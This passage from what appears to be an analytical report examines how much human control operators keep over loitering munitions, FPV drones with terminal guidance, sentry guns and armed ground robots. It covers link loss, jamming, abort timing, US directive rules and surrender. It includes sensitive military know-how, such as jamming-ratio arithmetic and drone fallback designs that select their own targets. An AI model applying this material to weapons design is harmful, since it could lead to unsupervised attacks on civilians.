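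The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody could call those drones off, but weaker evidence that they chose their own targets, since a drone without a radio could also fly to fixed coordinates. The evidence for target selection has to come from the recognition software and the reported behaviour, and "likely" seems about right. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argues that drones with machine learning still need an operator for tasks such as identifying targets, and generally need some communication with that operator. This may be true of most drones at the front, but it is hard to apply to one that cannot communicate.

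The best-known V2U attack predates these finds. According to the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, seven V2Us struck the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. He said they had apparently detected vehicles at a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, formed a circle and then dived. CSIS treats this as a case of drones leaving their planned route and choosing a target as a group. But the drones intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so a remote pilot may have been involved. Long War Journal is more cautious. If the targets were civilian and the drones found them without help, the software may have failed to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its programmers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides drive them. Better recognition software would correct the misidentification, but it would also make drones programmed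 to attack civilian vehicles better at finding them.

### The four emergencies

Autonomous munitions help in a sudden or massed attack because a crew can launch ten without approving ten targets one by one, so a queue of approvals does not overwhelm a single operator. But the crew cannot recall them after launch, and a crew in a hurry will probably use whatever target profiles and search areas are already loaded. The quality of those settings then depends on work that someone did hours or weeks earlier.

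These weapons handle a change at the target worse than any other emergency. If a radar crew surrenders and switches off its set, a munition like the Chien Hsiang may break off its attack, but it cannot detect the surrender. A munition with a camera can recognise soldiers putting up their hands only if someone has trained its software to do so. The law requires people to call off an attack in some circumstances, but a commander with no link to the munition cannot.

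Jamming cannot stop a munition that has no communications link, which is much of its appeal, but for the same reason its own side cannot stop it either. For a munition with two modes, such as the Mini Harpy, it matters a great deal what happens when the link is lost. If jamming cut the link while an operator was using the camera, the munition might ditch or carry on with its radar seeker. Carrying on would turn a semi-autonomous attack into an autonomous one without anyone deciding that it should.

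If a munition without a link misidentifies a target, its users can't see the mistake before the munition explodes. The mistake may also be repeated, because drones with the same software are likely to misidentify the same kind of van in the same way. Beskrestnov estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using 30 to 50 V2Us a day. Users can correct the mistake only between launches, by withholding the next munition. To do that, they need to find out from another source what the last one hit, because it sends no video.

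### "You can't recall a shell either"

The lack of an abort button doesn't by itself make a weapon uncontrolled. Defenders of autonomous munitions often point out that gunners can't recall an artillery shell, yet nobody calls a howitzer uncontrolled. But a munition like Harpy flies for much longer than a shell, and its user doesn't know in advance where it will strike.

Ignoring air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees over a distance R stays in the air for √(2R/g), where g is 9.8 m/s². For 20 km that gives √(40,000/9.8), or about 64 seconds. A real shell's flight time depends on the charge, the angle and the air, but is of the same order. Harpy's nine hours are about 500 times as long. Something can go wrong even in 64 seconds, since a bus at 50 km/h covers almost 900 m in that time, but nine hours is long enough for a whole village to fill with refugees.

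The gunners also chose the point of impact. An unguided shell may miss by a hundred metres or more at that range, but just before firing the crew can ask an observer what is at and around that point. The ICRC says in its 2021 statement that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose "the specific target" or exactly when and where the weapon strikes. To make the same check, Harpy's crew would have to know what is at and around every place in the search area where a matching radar might transmit, for as long as the munition is circling.

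The comparison with artillery works better for some autonomous munitions than for others. A Brimstone that flies 12 km at an average of 400 m/s is in the air for 30 seconds, less than the shell. If its search area is a few hundred metres of road that the pilot has just looked at, the pilot knows nearly as much as the gunners do. A Harpy is fairly close to artillery when it is sent to circle a known, isolated radar site for ten minutes, but not when it is sent to search a whole district for radar signals until its fuel runs out.

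## Semi-autonomous drones: control that depends on the link

The operator of a semi-autonomous drone watches video from its camera and chooses what it attacks. Unlike Harpy's crew, this operator can see the target and may be able to call off the attack after launch. But the video and commands travel over a link, usually radio, which the enemy will try to jam. Much of the recent evidence comes from Ukraine, where both sides use first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive aircraft that a pilot steers by live video.

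### From search to impact

To attack, the pilot first flies to an area and looks for a target on the video. The pilot then selects a target, such as one lorry rather than the one behind it, and decides to release the weapon against it. An ordinary FPV drone has no separate moment of release, because the pilot steers it until it hits and can turn away at any point. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target, and the software locks on to it and flies the drone the rest of the way.

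Defence Matters describes TFL-1, a camera-guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The operator points out the target, and the computer takes control once the camera confirms a lock, so one action both selects the target and hands over control. Requiring another button press after the lock would let the operator check what the software has locked on to, but would add about a second.

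The simplest trackers store the image patch the pilot marked and find the most similar patch in each new frame. Shadows and branches can spoil the match, so better trackers try to find the target again after losing it. Suppose a lorry driving at 15 m/s disappears under trees. After 2 seconds it is at most 30 m from where it vanished, but after 20 seconds it could be 300 m away, so the search area is a hundred times as large. By then the software is searching for anything that resembles the lorry, so the pilot's selection may no longer determine what the drone hits.

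TFL-1 steers the drone for the last 400 to 500 m, according to RBC-Ukraine, which cites Le Monde. At 25 m/s, as in the earlier bus example, 500 m takes 20 seconds. An abort over a short-range link takes 9.2 seconds, so a connected pilot can still prevent the harm if the bus comes into view within 10.8 seconds of lock-on. At 40 m/s, the flight takes 12.5 seconds, and the pilot can act only on a problem that appears in the first 3.3 seconds. If the link fails at lock-on, the pilot cannot intervene after that point at either speed.

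The attack therefore changes from a consent rule to a veto rule at lock-on, and from then on jamming can block the veto.

The Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, has the same weakness. Its maker, AeroVironment, advertises a "wave-off" function, which lets the operator abort an attack and then choose the same target or another. But Just Security reports that earlier versions could pursue a selected target even after losing their data connection. The wave-off needs that connection, so if the link fails after the operator selects a target, the munition can complete an attack that the operator is trying to cancel.

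### Hit rates with terminal guidance

DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports preliminary data from a single Ukrainian brigade in which The Fourth Law's modules raised the hit rate from 20% to 80%. The brigade would then need 1.25 drones per hit instead of 5. Even if the module adds 20% to the price of each drone, the top of DroneXL's range, a hit would cost only as much as 1.5 ordinary drones. These savings give units a strong reason to want the modules, whatever they think about autonomy.

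The evidence is thin, though. The brigade may have given the modules to its best pilots or used them on easier targets. DroneXL also gives a more general improvement of two to five times, while Defence Matters quotes company figures of two to four times and notes that no one has published independent test data. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that the first ten test launches all hit, but a module that hits 74% of the time would also do that in about one of every twenty such tests.

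A larger official trial, run by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1, the state's defence technology accelerator, was reported in September 2026. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (in English, "The drone itself finds and destroys the target"), each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 m away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass, and six of the seven did.

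That pass mark is lenient. If a module hits with probability p, its chance of at least two hits in three attempts is 3p² − 2p³, so a module that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing. The scenario also included no hand-flown drones for comparison.

It is also unclear whether the pilot or the software selected the target. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* quotes the ministry as saying that each drone had to "detect and acquire" a lightly armoured vehicle. The drones were semi-autonomous if the pilot pointed out the vehicle, but closer to autonomous weapons if the software found it.

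The headline's tenfold increase is in the number of AI-guided strikes, which would rise as more modules came into use even if none became more accurate. One pilot whose unit had tested an AI targeting system told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. The official trial suggests that newer modules handle moving vehicles better, at least on a test range.

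### Why jamming pushes designers towards autonomy

Jamming is usually worst near the target, where the enemy has put the jammer. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so with similar antennas and a clear line of sight, the ratio at the drone's receiver is:

jamming ÷ signal = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²

Suppose the operator is 5 km from the target, and a jammer as powerful as the operator's transmitter is beside the target. When the drone is halfway to the target, the jamming and the signal are equally strong. At 500 m from the target, the jamming is 81 times as strong as the signal, and at 100 m it is about 2,400 times as strong. Radios that change frequency can tolerate more jamming, but the ratio still rises steeply as the drone approaches. The operator's receiver is much further from the jammer than the drone is, so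 the operator may still see the bus on video after the drone has stopped receiving commands.

Terminal guidance gets the drone through the last 500 m. But if the enemy uses a jammer 25 times as powerful, the ratio reaches 81 when the drone is still 1.8 km away. With a camera that is 1,920 pixels wide and has a 90-degree view, a 6 m lorry is about 12 pixels wide at 500 m and 3 pixels wide at 1.8 km. The pilot probably can't identify a lorry from 3 pixels, so the link may fail before the pilot can select a target, and terminal guidance doesn't help with that. Designers can make the link more robust or have software look for the target.

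An expert who spoke to UNN describes the second option, in which the operator guides the drone to the target area and, if contact is lost, the drone finds and identifies the target on its own. If it searches using a description of a type of target, it has become an autonomous weapon. The expert warns that an error on a 200 km flight could make such a drone a danger to civilians or its own side.

Most drones at the front have not reached this stage. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that AI takes over particular functions, such as tracking, but typically not the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target. Russia's Tyuvik attack drones strike by themselves only after an operator has chosen the target, according to developers cited by the Institute for the Study of War. But terminal guidance is spreading to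 longer-range drones. The website Trench Art reports that Ukraine put it on short-range FPV drones on a large scale from 2025 and on fixed-wing drones, which fly further, in 2026.

### What the drone does when the link fails

Designers have five main options:

| Response | Who chose the target | Kind of weapon | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | No attack | Semi-autonomous | An armed drone flies back towards its own side |
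| Circle and wait | No attack unless the link returns | Semi-autonomous | The battery runs out and the drone comes down |
| Crash in a safe place | No attack | Semi-autonomous | The place is no longer empty, or explosive remains in the wreck |
| Continue to the selected target | Operator | Semi-autonomous | Nobody can stop the attack |
| Search for a new target | Software | Autonomous | Nobody chose this target or can stop the attack |

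Only the last response turns the drone into an autonomous weapon. A drone that returns when it loses its link and one that continues are both semi-autonomous, but the passengers on the bus survive if it returns and die if it continues. Someone judging control therefore needs to know how the drone responds to a lost link as well as its category. A drone that switches between tanks in a column the operator selected is still semi-autonomous, provided it can tell which tanks belong to the column.

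The first three responses depend on navigation, which the enemy may also be jamming. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that can either return home or fly on through the jammed area until it picks up satellite navigation again. A drone with no other way to find its position can't be relied on to reach home or a safe place to crash.

A designer could also make the attack depend on the link, so that the drone turns away if it receives no signal from the operator for one second. This would keep the consent rule in force almost until impact. It would also let anyone with a good jammer stop the attack, which few armies would accept when the target is a tank firing at their troops. When the target is a lone lorry near a village, losing some attacks may be worth it. The designer could therefore let the operator choose, for each target, how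 the drone responds to a lost link.

Ukraine prepared for the radio link to fail in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 quadcopter attack on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final targets on their screens, but each drone could adjust its flight path after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets with its own software, and detonate on impact.

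The fallback was semi-autonomous if the operator had picked a bomber before the link failed, because the drone was then carrying out a human selection. If the link failed first and the software chose the bomber, the attack was autonomous. Just Security's account does not establish that any drone had to do this. An airfield is an unusually favourable place for such a fallback because parked bombers are large, distinctive and usually far from civilian traffic, and the same software would be much more dangerous over a road.

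### The American rule on lost communications

The 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 had an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications failed or degraded, the weapon was not allowed to select and engage targets that had "not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". A drone could continue to its selected target but not look for a new one.

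The US Department of Defense left that sentence out of the 2023 version, but the practical change is smaller than it looks. The 2012 text allowed a weapon that broke the rule if three senior officials approved it before development and again before fielding. Under the 2023 text, a drone that is meant to hunt for new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the new wording makes clear that any weapon with such a mode must go through senior review. The exceptions are mainly for defensive weapons, and an attack drone that hunts for vehicles would not normally qualify.

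The revision still removed a clear prohibition. The 2012 rule specified what the weapon must not do when communications failed, whatever its designers intended, while the 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what it is "intended" to engage. If a drone lost its link and its tracker jumped from the selected lorry to a passing bus, that would arguably have breached a specific design requirement under the 2012 rule. Under the 2023 text it would be a failure, and designers have a general duty to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which is harder to test than a clear prohibition.

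The rule may change again. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That period ended in early September, but no new version appears to be public.

### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone avoids jamming without taking over more tasks from its operator. It unwinds a thin glass cable that carries video and commands as it flies, so there is no radio signal to jam. Fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Vitaliy Goncharuk, a technology executive who used to chair Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia had scaled up fibre optics while Ukrainian industry concentrated on terminal guidance, and that the cable had proved far more effective.

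The cable keeps the pilot connected, so an abort command will probably arrive, but it does not make the pilot react any faster. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 km/s and covers 20 km in a ten-thousandth of a second, so almost all the remaining delay is in the camera and screen. At 25 m/s, the bus must still come into view more than 225 m before impact, compared with 230 m over a short-range radio link.

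Cables add weight, limit range and can snag or snap, and a snapped cable breaks the link. But human control is easiest to judge when a pilot steers the drone by cable all the way to the target. Both versions of the American directive exclude munitions that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided munitions. A hand-flown fibre-optic drone therefore seems to fall outside the directive, although adding terminal guidance could bring it within scope.

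### Changing category through a setting or an order

A drone can change category without looking any different. One setting may determine what the drone does when the link fails, and another may determine how long the tracker searches for a lost target. Users can update TFL-1's software in minutes, according to UNITED24 Media, so an inspector who examined a drone last month may know little about how it will behave today. As with the Kargu-2 in Libya, investigators need the settings and log from the flight to show who selected a target.

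An order can have the same effect. If a commander told the crew of Anduril's Altius drones to stop approving each target and let the drones attack unless someone objected, and the software allowed it, the drones would become operator-supervised autonomous weapons. If the commander instead kept the approval step but ordered the crew to approve every target the software marked, the drones would still count as semi-autonomous, but the approval would provide very little human control.

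The 2023 directive addresses some of this by requiring combatant commanders to ensure that, without specific approval, nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that takes it outside the categories exempt from senior review. But American doctrine may be moving towards the veto rule. Bloomberg reports in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV, that targeting guidance approved in April 2026 envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

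### One operator and several drones

An attack with a single FPV drone currently takes three to six people, according to CSIS, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander who decides on the attack. Armies want one person to control several drones instead, and Anduril advertises teams of drones under one operator.

Suppose one operator supervises several drones that all lock on 20 seconds before impact, and watches each video in turn for 3 seconds. With five drones, the operator is away from each video for 12 seconds at a time. If the bus appears just as the operator looks away, the abort takes 12 + 9.2 = 21.2 seconds, which is too long even if the bus appears at lock-on. With four drones, the same delay is 18.2 seconds, so the operator can stop the attack only if the bus appears within 1.8 seconds of lock-on. These calculations assume that people respond as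 quickly with four videos as with one, but experiments on divided attention give reason to doubt this.

Staggering the attacks would help. An alarm that told the operator which video to watch would also help, if the software could recognise the problem. Drones do not become autonomous when software assigns them to targets that the operator has already picked. But a busy operator will be tempted to give broader instructions, such as "attack the vehicles along that tree line". Unless such an instruction refers to particular vehicles already on the screen, it leaves the software to select the targets, as a single approval for a whole missile raid does.

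A single jammer may also cut the links to all the drones at once. If that happens just after an operator has released five of them, the operator can no longer stop any of the attacks.

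## Combat robots: repeated chances to stop, and repeated chances to fire

A combat robot that loses its link can stand still and hold its fire until the link returns, without crashing or hitting anything. It also survives its own attacks, so it can retreat, wait while an operator takes a second look, and fire again. An operator who notices a mistake can therefore stop the next shot, but not one already fired.

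How much a chance to stop the robot limits a mistake depends on how its gun fires. Suppose a machine gun fires 10 rounds a second and a stop command takes 7.2 seconds to arrive, based on the response time and short-range link delay given earlier. If the gun fires continuously, it fires 72 rounds before the command arrives. If software limits it to half-second bursts with at least 8 seconds between them, the operator can stop it after the first 5 rounds. However, few soldiers would want that pause while a squad is rushing their trench.

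Reuse also lets an undetected fault recur. Suppose a robot's software wrongly classes one passer-by in a thousand as an armed soldier, and 50 people pass each day. Over 45 days, 2,250 people pass, and the chance of at least one wrong classification is 1 − 0.999²²⁵⁰, or about 89%. This calculation assumes the errors are independent, but they probably aren't, because software that mistakes a farmer's hoe for a rifle may do so every morning the farmer walks past.

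### One engagement by remote control, one under supervision

*Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack near Dobropillya in eastern Ukraine. Five Russian soldiers had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied a few small buildings. Operators killed them with three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying heavy machine guns, without sending any troops.

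In a typical engagement of this kind, the aerial drones show the surroundings while the ground robot's operator drives into range, stops and aims through the robot's camera. The operator decides that a particular person is an enemy soldier, fires a burst, then checks the result through the same camera and decides again whether to fire. The pilot of an exploding drone cannot do this. Each burst has its own last point of intervention, and the gun does not fire if the operator does nothing.

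By contrast, a sentry gun in supervised mode can fire unless the operator overrides it. One such gun is the Super aEgis II, a turret made by the South Korean company DoDAAM. It can detect a human-sized target at up to 3 km by day and 2.2 km by night, according to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The turret locks on and can challenge the person through a speech system before it fires. SIPRI notes that sentry guns recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so they can't tell a civilian from a soldier.

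The operator often has plenty of time. Someone who comes into view at 3 km and walks at 1.4 m/s takes 26 minutes to reach a firing line 800 m from the gun. But if that person steps out of a wood 10 m short of the line, the operator has only 7.1 of the 7.2 seconds needed. Requiring the operator's consent puts the defender at almost no disadvantage when people approach slowly across open ground. Supervised mode is faster when people appear suddenly or in large numbers.

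*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) defends supervised guns on the Korean border because waves of attackers could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot, and a sniper could escape while the gun waited for permission. The argument is sound for a mass assault, but an exchange of fire in the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas on 3 May 2020 gives reason to doubt that operator approval is the main cause of delay in smaller incidents.

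Yang, a reporter for the Asia Business Daily, writes that North Korean rounds hit a South Korean guard post at about 7:41 a.m. and that a battalion commander ordered return fire at 7:56. Between 8:01 and 8:04 the crew tried to fire a remote-controlled machine gun, but its firing pin had broken, and three attempts to fix the system failed. At 8:13, 32 minutes after the first impact, they fired a lighter gun that they had moved across the post. Approving the shot on a screen would have added only seconds. Firing sooner might not have been better, since United Nations Command (2020) found that both sides had violated the armistice that day.

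### What South Korea's sentry guns could do

Accounts of Samsung's SGR-A1, an earlier South Korean sentry gun, conflict on whether it could fire by itself. Velez-Green thinks reliable reports indicate that it had a supervised autonomous mode. He cites a university report for the US Office of Naval Research, and a 2007 remark by the leader of Samsung's team that the decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot", which he takes to imply that the robot could make it. But a Samsung spokesman said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically. SIPRI's account agrees with Samsung's. The gun reportedly alerts an operator, who takes control, warns the intruder and decides whether to shoot. Each gun reportedly needs at least an operator and a commander.

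The team leader's remark is weak evidence, because an engineer could say the same about a gun with no automatic mode. Samsung's denial is weak evidence too, since, as Velez-Green points out, neither the company nor South Korea could have admitted to such a mode after the bad publicity. The sources also disagree about where the gun was used. Velez-Green reports that several were operational in the DMZ, but SIPRI says that the armistice forbids such weapons there, and that the army tried the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq before retiring it. Neither source describes the gun firing on its own.

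The evidence on the Super aEgis II is clearer. SIPRI reports that DoDAAM designed it to carry out the whole attack without a person, but prospective buyers worried about mistakes. The company then offered three modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot. In the second, the gun acts by itself under supervision, and in the third it acts unsupervised. DoDAAM said all its users had chosen the first.

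IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* describes the same turret as detecting and firing at people autonomously. The two accounts are compatible because one describes what the gun can do and the other describes how its owners have set it. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* lists both manual and autonomous firing as features. StrategyPage (2020) adds that the maker can modify most of the safety features at a customer's request, and that it is unclear whether the gun has ever hit anyone in automatic mode.

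Someone assessing an installed gun therefore needs to check its current settings and find out who can change them. A password entry shows that an authorised person unlocked the gun, but if one entry unlocks it for a whole shift, the assessor can't tell from that entry whether anyone examined a particular target.

### Automatic driving and automatic firing

When a ground robot is called "autonomous", the word often refers to its driving. A robot that follows a road by itself while a person aims and fires its gun is not an autonomous weapon. A sentry gun counts as an autonomous weapon if it selects its own targets, even though it can't move from its position.

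Automatic driving still affects human control because it determines where the gun is. A self-driving robot may stop behind a hill that blocks its radio, or where a village lies directly behind the target. A simple safeguard is to let the gun fire only when the robot has stopped and the operator has checked the view.

American plans do not specify which kind of autonomy the Army wants. It cancelled its Robotic Combat Vehicle programme in 2025, apparently because each vehicle would have cost nearly $3 million, and then sought a cheaper robot to fight alongside infantry, according to the Cypriot news site Philenews. Guidance issued on 1 October 2026 calls for faster fielding of "autonomous fires" and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027, National Law Review reports. "Fires" usually means artillery, rockets and missiles. The combat vehicles might drive themselves,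 select their own targets or do both, and supervising automated driving is very different from supervising automated target selection.

The reorganisation extends beyond the Army. Each service will set up its own component of a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

### The Uran-9 in Syria

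Russia's Uran-9 is a remote-controlled tracked vehicle about the size of a small tank, with a 30 mm cannon. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) summarises a conference paper that Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, gave in April 2018 on the vehicle's trial in Syria. The Uran-9's designers intended operators to control it from up to 3 km away, but among low buildings the actual range was 300 to 500 m. Operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

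The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* explains that hills and buildings block signals to ground vehicles but not to high-flying drones. With both antennas 2 m above flat ground, the Earth's curvature alone would allow a range of almost 12 km, according to the radio-horizon formula. The article also points out that the short control range is likely to expose the control vehicle to enemy fire, so the operator may be making decisions under attack.

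The 19 losses lasted at most 3 hours and 17 minutes in total, but calculating a failure rate would also require the total operating time. Task & Purpose also notes that the meaning of "loss of control" is unclear. The robot may have stopped or continued with its last command. If it kept moving at 10 km/h, it would have covered about 170 m in a minute. Bendett himself qualifies the account with "if true".

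The cannon also fired late or not at all. Overt Defense's *Russia’s Killer UGV “Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks”* (2019) mentions "significant delays" after operators gave the command to fire. Such a delay is dangerous because a child could run into the street after the operator presses the button but before the gun fires. One remedy is to make each fire command expire after, say, one second. An abort should also cancel any pending command.

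### Ukraine's armed robots

Ukraine uses smaller, cheaper machines in much larger numbers. Its ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, but that figure includes supply runs and evacuations as well as combat.

Soha's *Ukraine tung vũ khí đáng sợ* ("Ukraine deploys a fearsome weapon"), a Vietnamese article based on Forbes, reports that Ukraine released its first video of an armed ground robot leading an assault in 2024. A few months later, Ukraine carried out what the article calls the first successful all-robot assault, using aerial drones and ground robots. "All-robot" means that only robots were at the front, but people may still have chosen the targets. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated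 the robots in a later attack.

The longest reported defence lasted 45 days. *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026) identifies the machine as a Droid TW 12.7, which carries a heavy machine gun. According to Soha, its operators controlled it from cover and brought it back every 48 hours to recharge and reload. That makes about 22 trips over the 45 days. Each trip left the position without a gun unless a second robot took over, but it also gave the crew a chance to check the machine for hidden faults. The claim of a 45-day defence comes from the brigade that used the robot, and the brigade had good reason to publicise a success.

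### What the robot does when control fails

A lost link or a fault calls for one decision about the wheels and another about the gun. A halted robot may still be able to fire, and a robot on its way home may have its gun locked. The main options have different costs:

| Response | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The robot drives on with nobody in control | The enemy may capture or destroy it, or it may block a road |
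| Hold fire | The gun fires when nobody can stop it | Troops who rely on the gun are exposed |
| Return | The enemy captures the robot | The position is empty, and an armed robot drives unsupervised towards its own side |
| Continue defending | An attack gets through while the link is down | The gun selects targets with no supervisor |

Halting and holding fire is usually safest for bystanders, and it has fewer drawbacks on the ground than in the air. A drone waiting for its link to return drains its battery within minutes, while a parked robot can wait for hours. An army can also more easily afford to lose a halted robot if it is cheap. Soha puts the price of armed robots from DevDroid, the Droid's manufacturer, at $26,000 to $29,000 each, about a hundredth of the price of the cancelled American vehicle.

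Many more people can die if the gun stops firing while soldiers are asleep in a trench behind the robot, and an enemy can cause this with a jammer just before attacking. An alarm in the trench and a cable connection to the gun would let those soldiers take over. Unlike the Korean guard post, a position held only by a robot has no second gun and no people to move one.

The case for continuing to defend is stronger when the target is a missile. Israel's Trophy system shoots down projectiles aimed at a vehicle, and SIPRI reports that on an uncrewed vehicle it appears to shut down when communication with the operator fails. This stops it from firing unsupervised near bystanders, but it leaves the robot unprotected when jamming may signal an attack. By contrast, Breaking Defense reports that American policy allows some networked defences against massed attack, such as air and missile defences,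 to fire even if the network fails and the remote supervisor can't see what is happening.

A machine gun that keeps selecting human targets without a link to an operator is much harder to justify. If it fires on an approaching refugee, it may have no way to detect the mistake, and it may repeat it with everyone who follows.

### Why cutting the power may not be enough

Velez-Green describes two ways to disable a sentry gun. A "soft-kill" is a signal sent by cable or radio, which requires a working link. A "hard-kill" is a switch on the machine itself, so someone has to walk up to a gun that may be shooting at the wrong people. He concedes that neither would necessarily save the first victims, because the operator is unlikely to foresee the mistake.

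An emergency stop can often make a factory machine safe by cutting the power, but a loaded gun is still dangerous without electricity because its energy comes from the cartridges. After long firing, heat from the barrel can set off a round left in the chamber. If the safety catch needs a motor to close, it stays open when the power is cut. The vehicle may roll downhill if its brakes need power, and the turret may swing. The cameras and radio also go dead, so the operator can't confirm that the gun is safe or see who is approaching it.

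A better emergency stop blocks the firing mechanism first. A spring can do this as soon as power or the control signal is lost, without relying on the software that chose the target. The system should then apply the brakes, lock the turret and keep the cameras and radio running on a separate supply. The operator needs confirmation that the block has worked, since sending a command doesn't prove the gun received it. The gun should stay blocked until a person deliberately re-arms it, even if the computer restarts. Someone must still unload it before anyone can treat it as safe, and a robot that carries explosives needs a separate way to disarm the fuse.

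If every brief radio fault blocks the gun until someone visits it, troops will often lose its protection and may be tempted to bypass the stop mechanism. They would be less tempted if the gun automatically held fire during a short fault and needed a deliberate re-arm only after an emergency stop or a long loss of control.

### Surrendering to a robot

In January 2026, a video appeared to show three Russian soldiers surrendering to an armed Ukrainian robot. Tangermann's *Russian Soldiers Seen Surrendering to Gun-Wielding Robot* describes them coming out of a building with their arms raised, one apparently covered in blood, while a separate drone seemed to watch them. The Greek news site Enikos adds that they then lay down in the snow. Soha reports that such surrenders had happened before, but this was apparently the first on video.

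The law protects people who surrender, but the operator has to notice them first. With the same camera as in the drone example, a raised arm 0.6 m long spans about 6 pixels at 100 m and only 1 at 500 m. Zooming in from a 90-degree view to a 9-degree view increases this to about 15 pixels at 500 m, but the picture is then only 79 m wide at that distance, so the operator may miss someone surrendering outside it. A second camera in the air helps if its operator can talk to the person controlling the gun.

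Software might notice raised arms sooner than a tired operator would, and SIPRI reports that the SGR-A1 could recognise them as a sign of surrender. But software that looks for raised arms could miss a wounded man who cannot lift his, or a soldier who throws down his rifle and lies flat. An enemy who knew that raised arms stopped the gun could also use the gesture to get close to it. It would be safer for the software to hold fire whenever it detects a possible surrender, and leave all other decisions to the operator, than to decide that someone has not surrendered.

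The soldiers must also know that the robot is there. According to Noone, the squad near Dobropillya never heard the robots that killed them, so they had no chance to surrender before the attack began. A loudspeaker warning would offer that chance, but the operators would lose the advantage of surprise.

Once someone surrenders, a robot with only a gun and a camera can do little more than hold fire and keep watch. If it also has a loudspeaker, its operator can give instructions. It can't search prisoners for weapons or treat the wounded. The operator may have to direct prisoners to soldiers some distance away, past mines and past drones whose pilots don't know about the surrender. If nobody can collect them, the robot has to leave them behind or stay with them while its battery runs down.

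One advantage of remote operation is that a robot's operator risks only the machine, while an infantryman who suspects a trick may fear for his life. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* quotes a description of such a robot as "a hunk of iron sent to do the job". An operator who thinks of it that way can wait before firing. The known surrenders show that this can work, but not how often, because a surrender that an operator missed is unlikely to appear in a publicity video.

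How the robot is set to respond to a lost link matters even after the operator has accepted a surrender. If the link fails while three prisoners are lying in front of the robot, a robot set to hold fire may let them escape, while one set to continue defending may shoot them when they stand up.

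## What operators do when seconds remain

Operators can fail to stop a weapon even when they have enough time. The best evidence comes from air and missile defence, where crews have supervised highly automated weapons since the 1980s and official inquiries have reconstructed some of the worst mistakes.

### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Aegis does a similar job on US Navy ships. Both display each object on their radar as a "track", and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, show that their modes match closely:

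| Patriot mode | Aegis equivalent | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Labels each track as friend, unknown or hostile |
| Automatic identification | Identification doctrine | Can check the label that the software gives |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine | Fires at threats that the software has picked out |
| Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine | Can halt an attack that the software has started |

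An Aegis "doctrine" is a set of rules that the crew can switch on. The rules label each track based on its position, speed and electronic emissions, and on its response to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code.

A weapon in semi-automatic mode fires only if the operator consents, while one in automatic mode fires unless the operator vetoes the shot. But an operator who consents is often approving both the shot and the software's identification of the target.

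Crews switch to automatic in a saturation attack because one person can't approve shots fast enough. Phalanx, for example, is a rapid-fire gun that defends a ship at close range. If it can hit a missile only within the last 2 km, a missile flying at 900 m/s covers that distance in 2.2 seconds, so the crew must decide before the missile comes within range.

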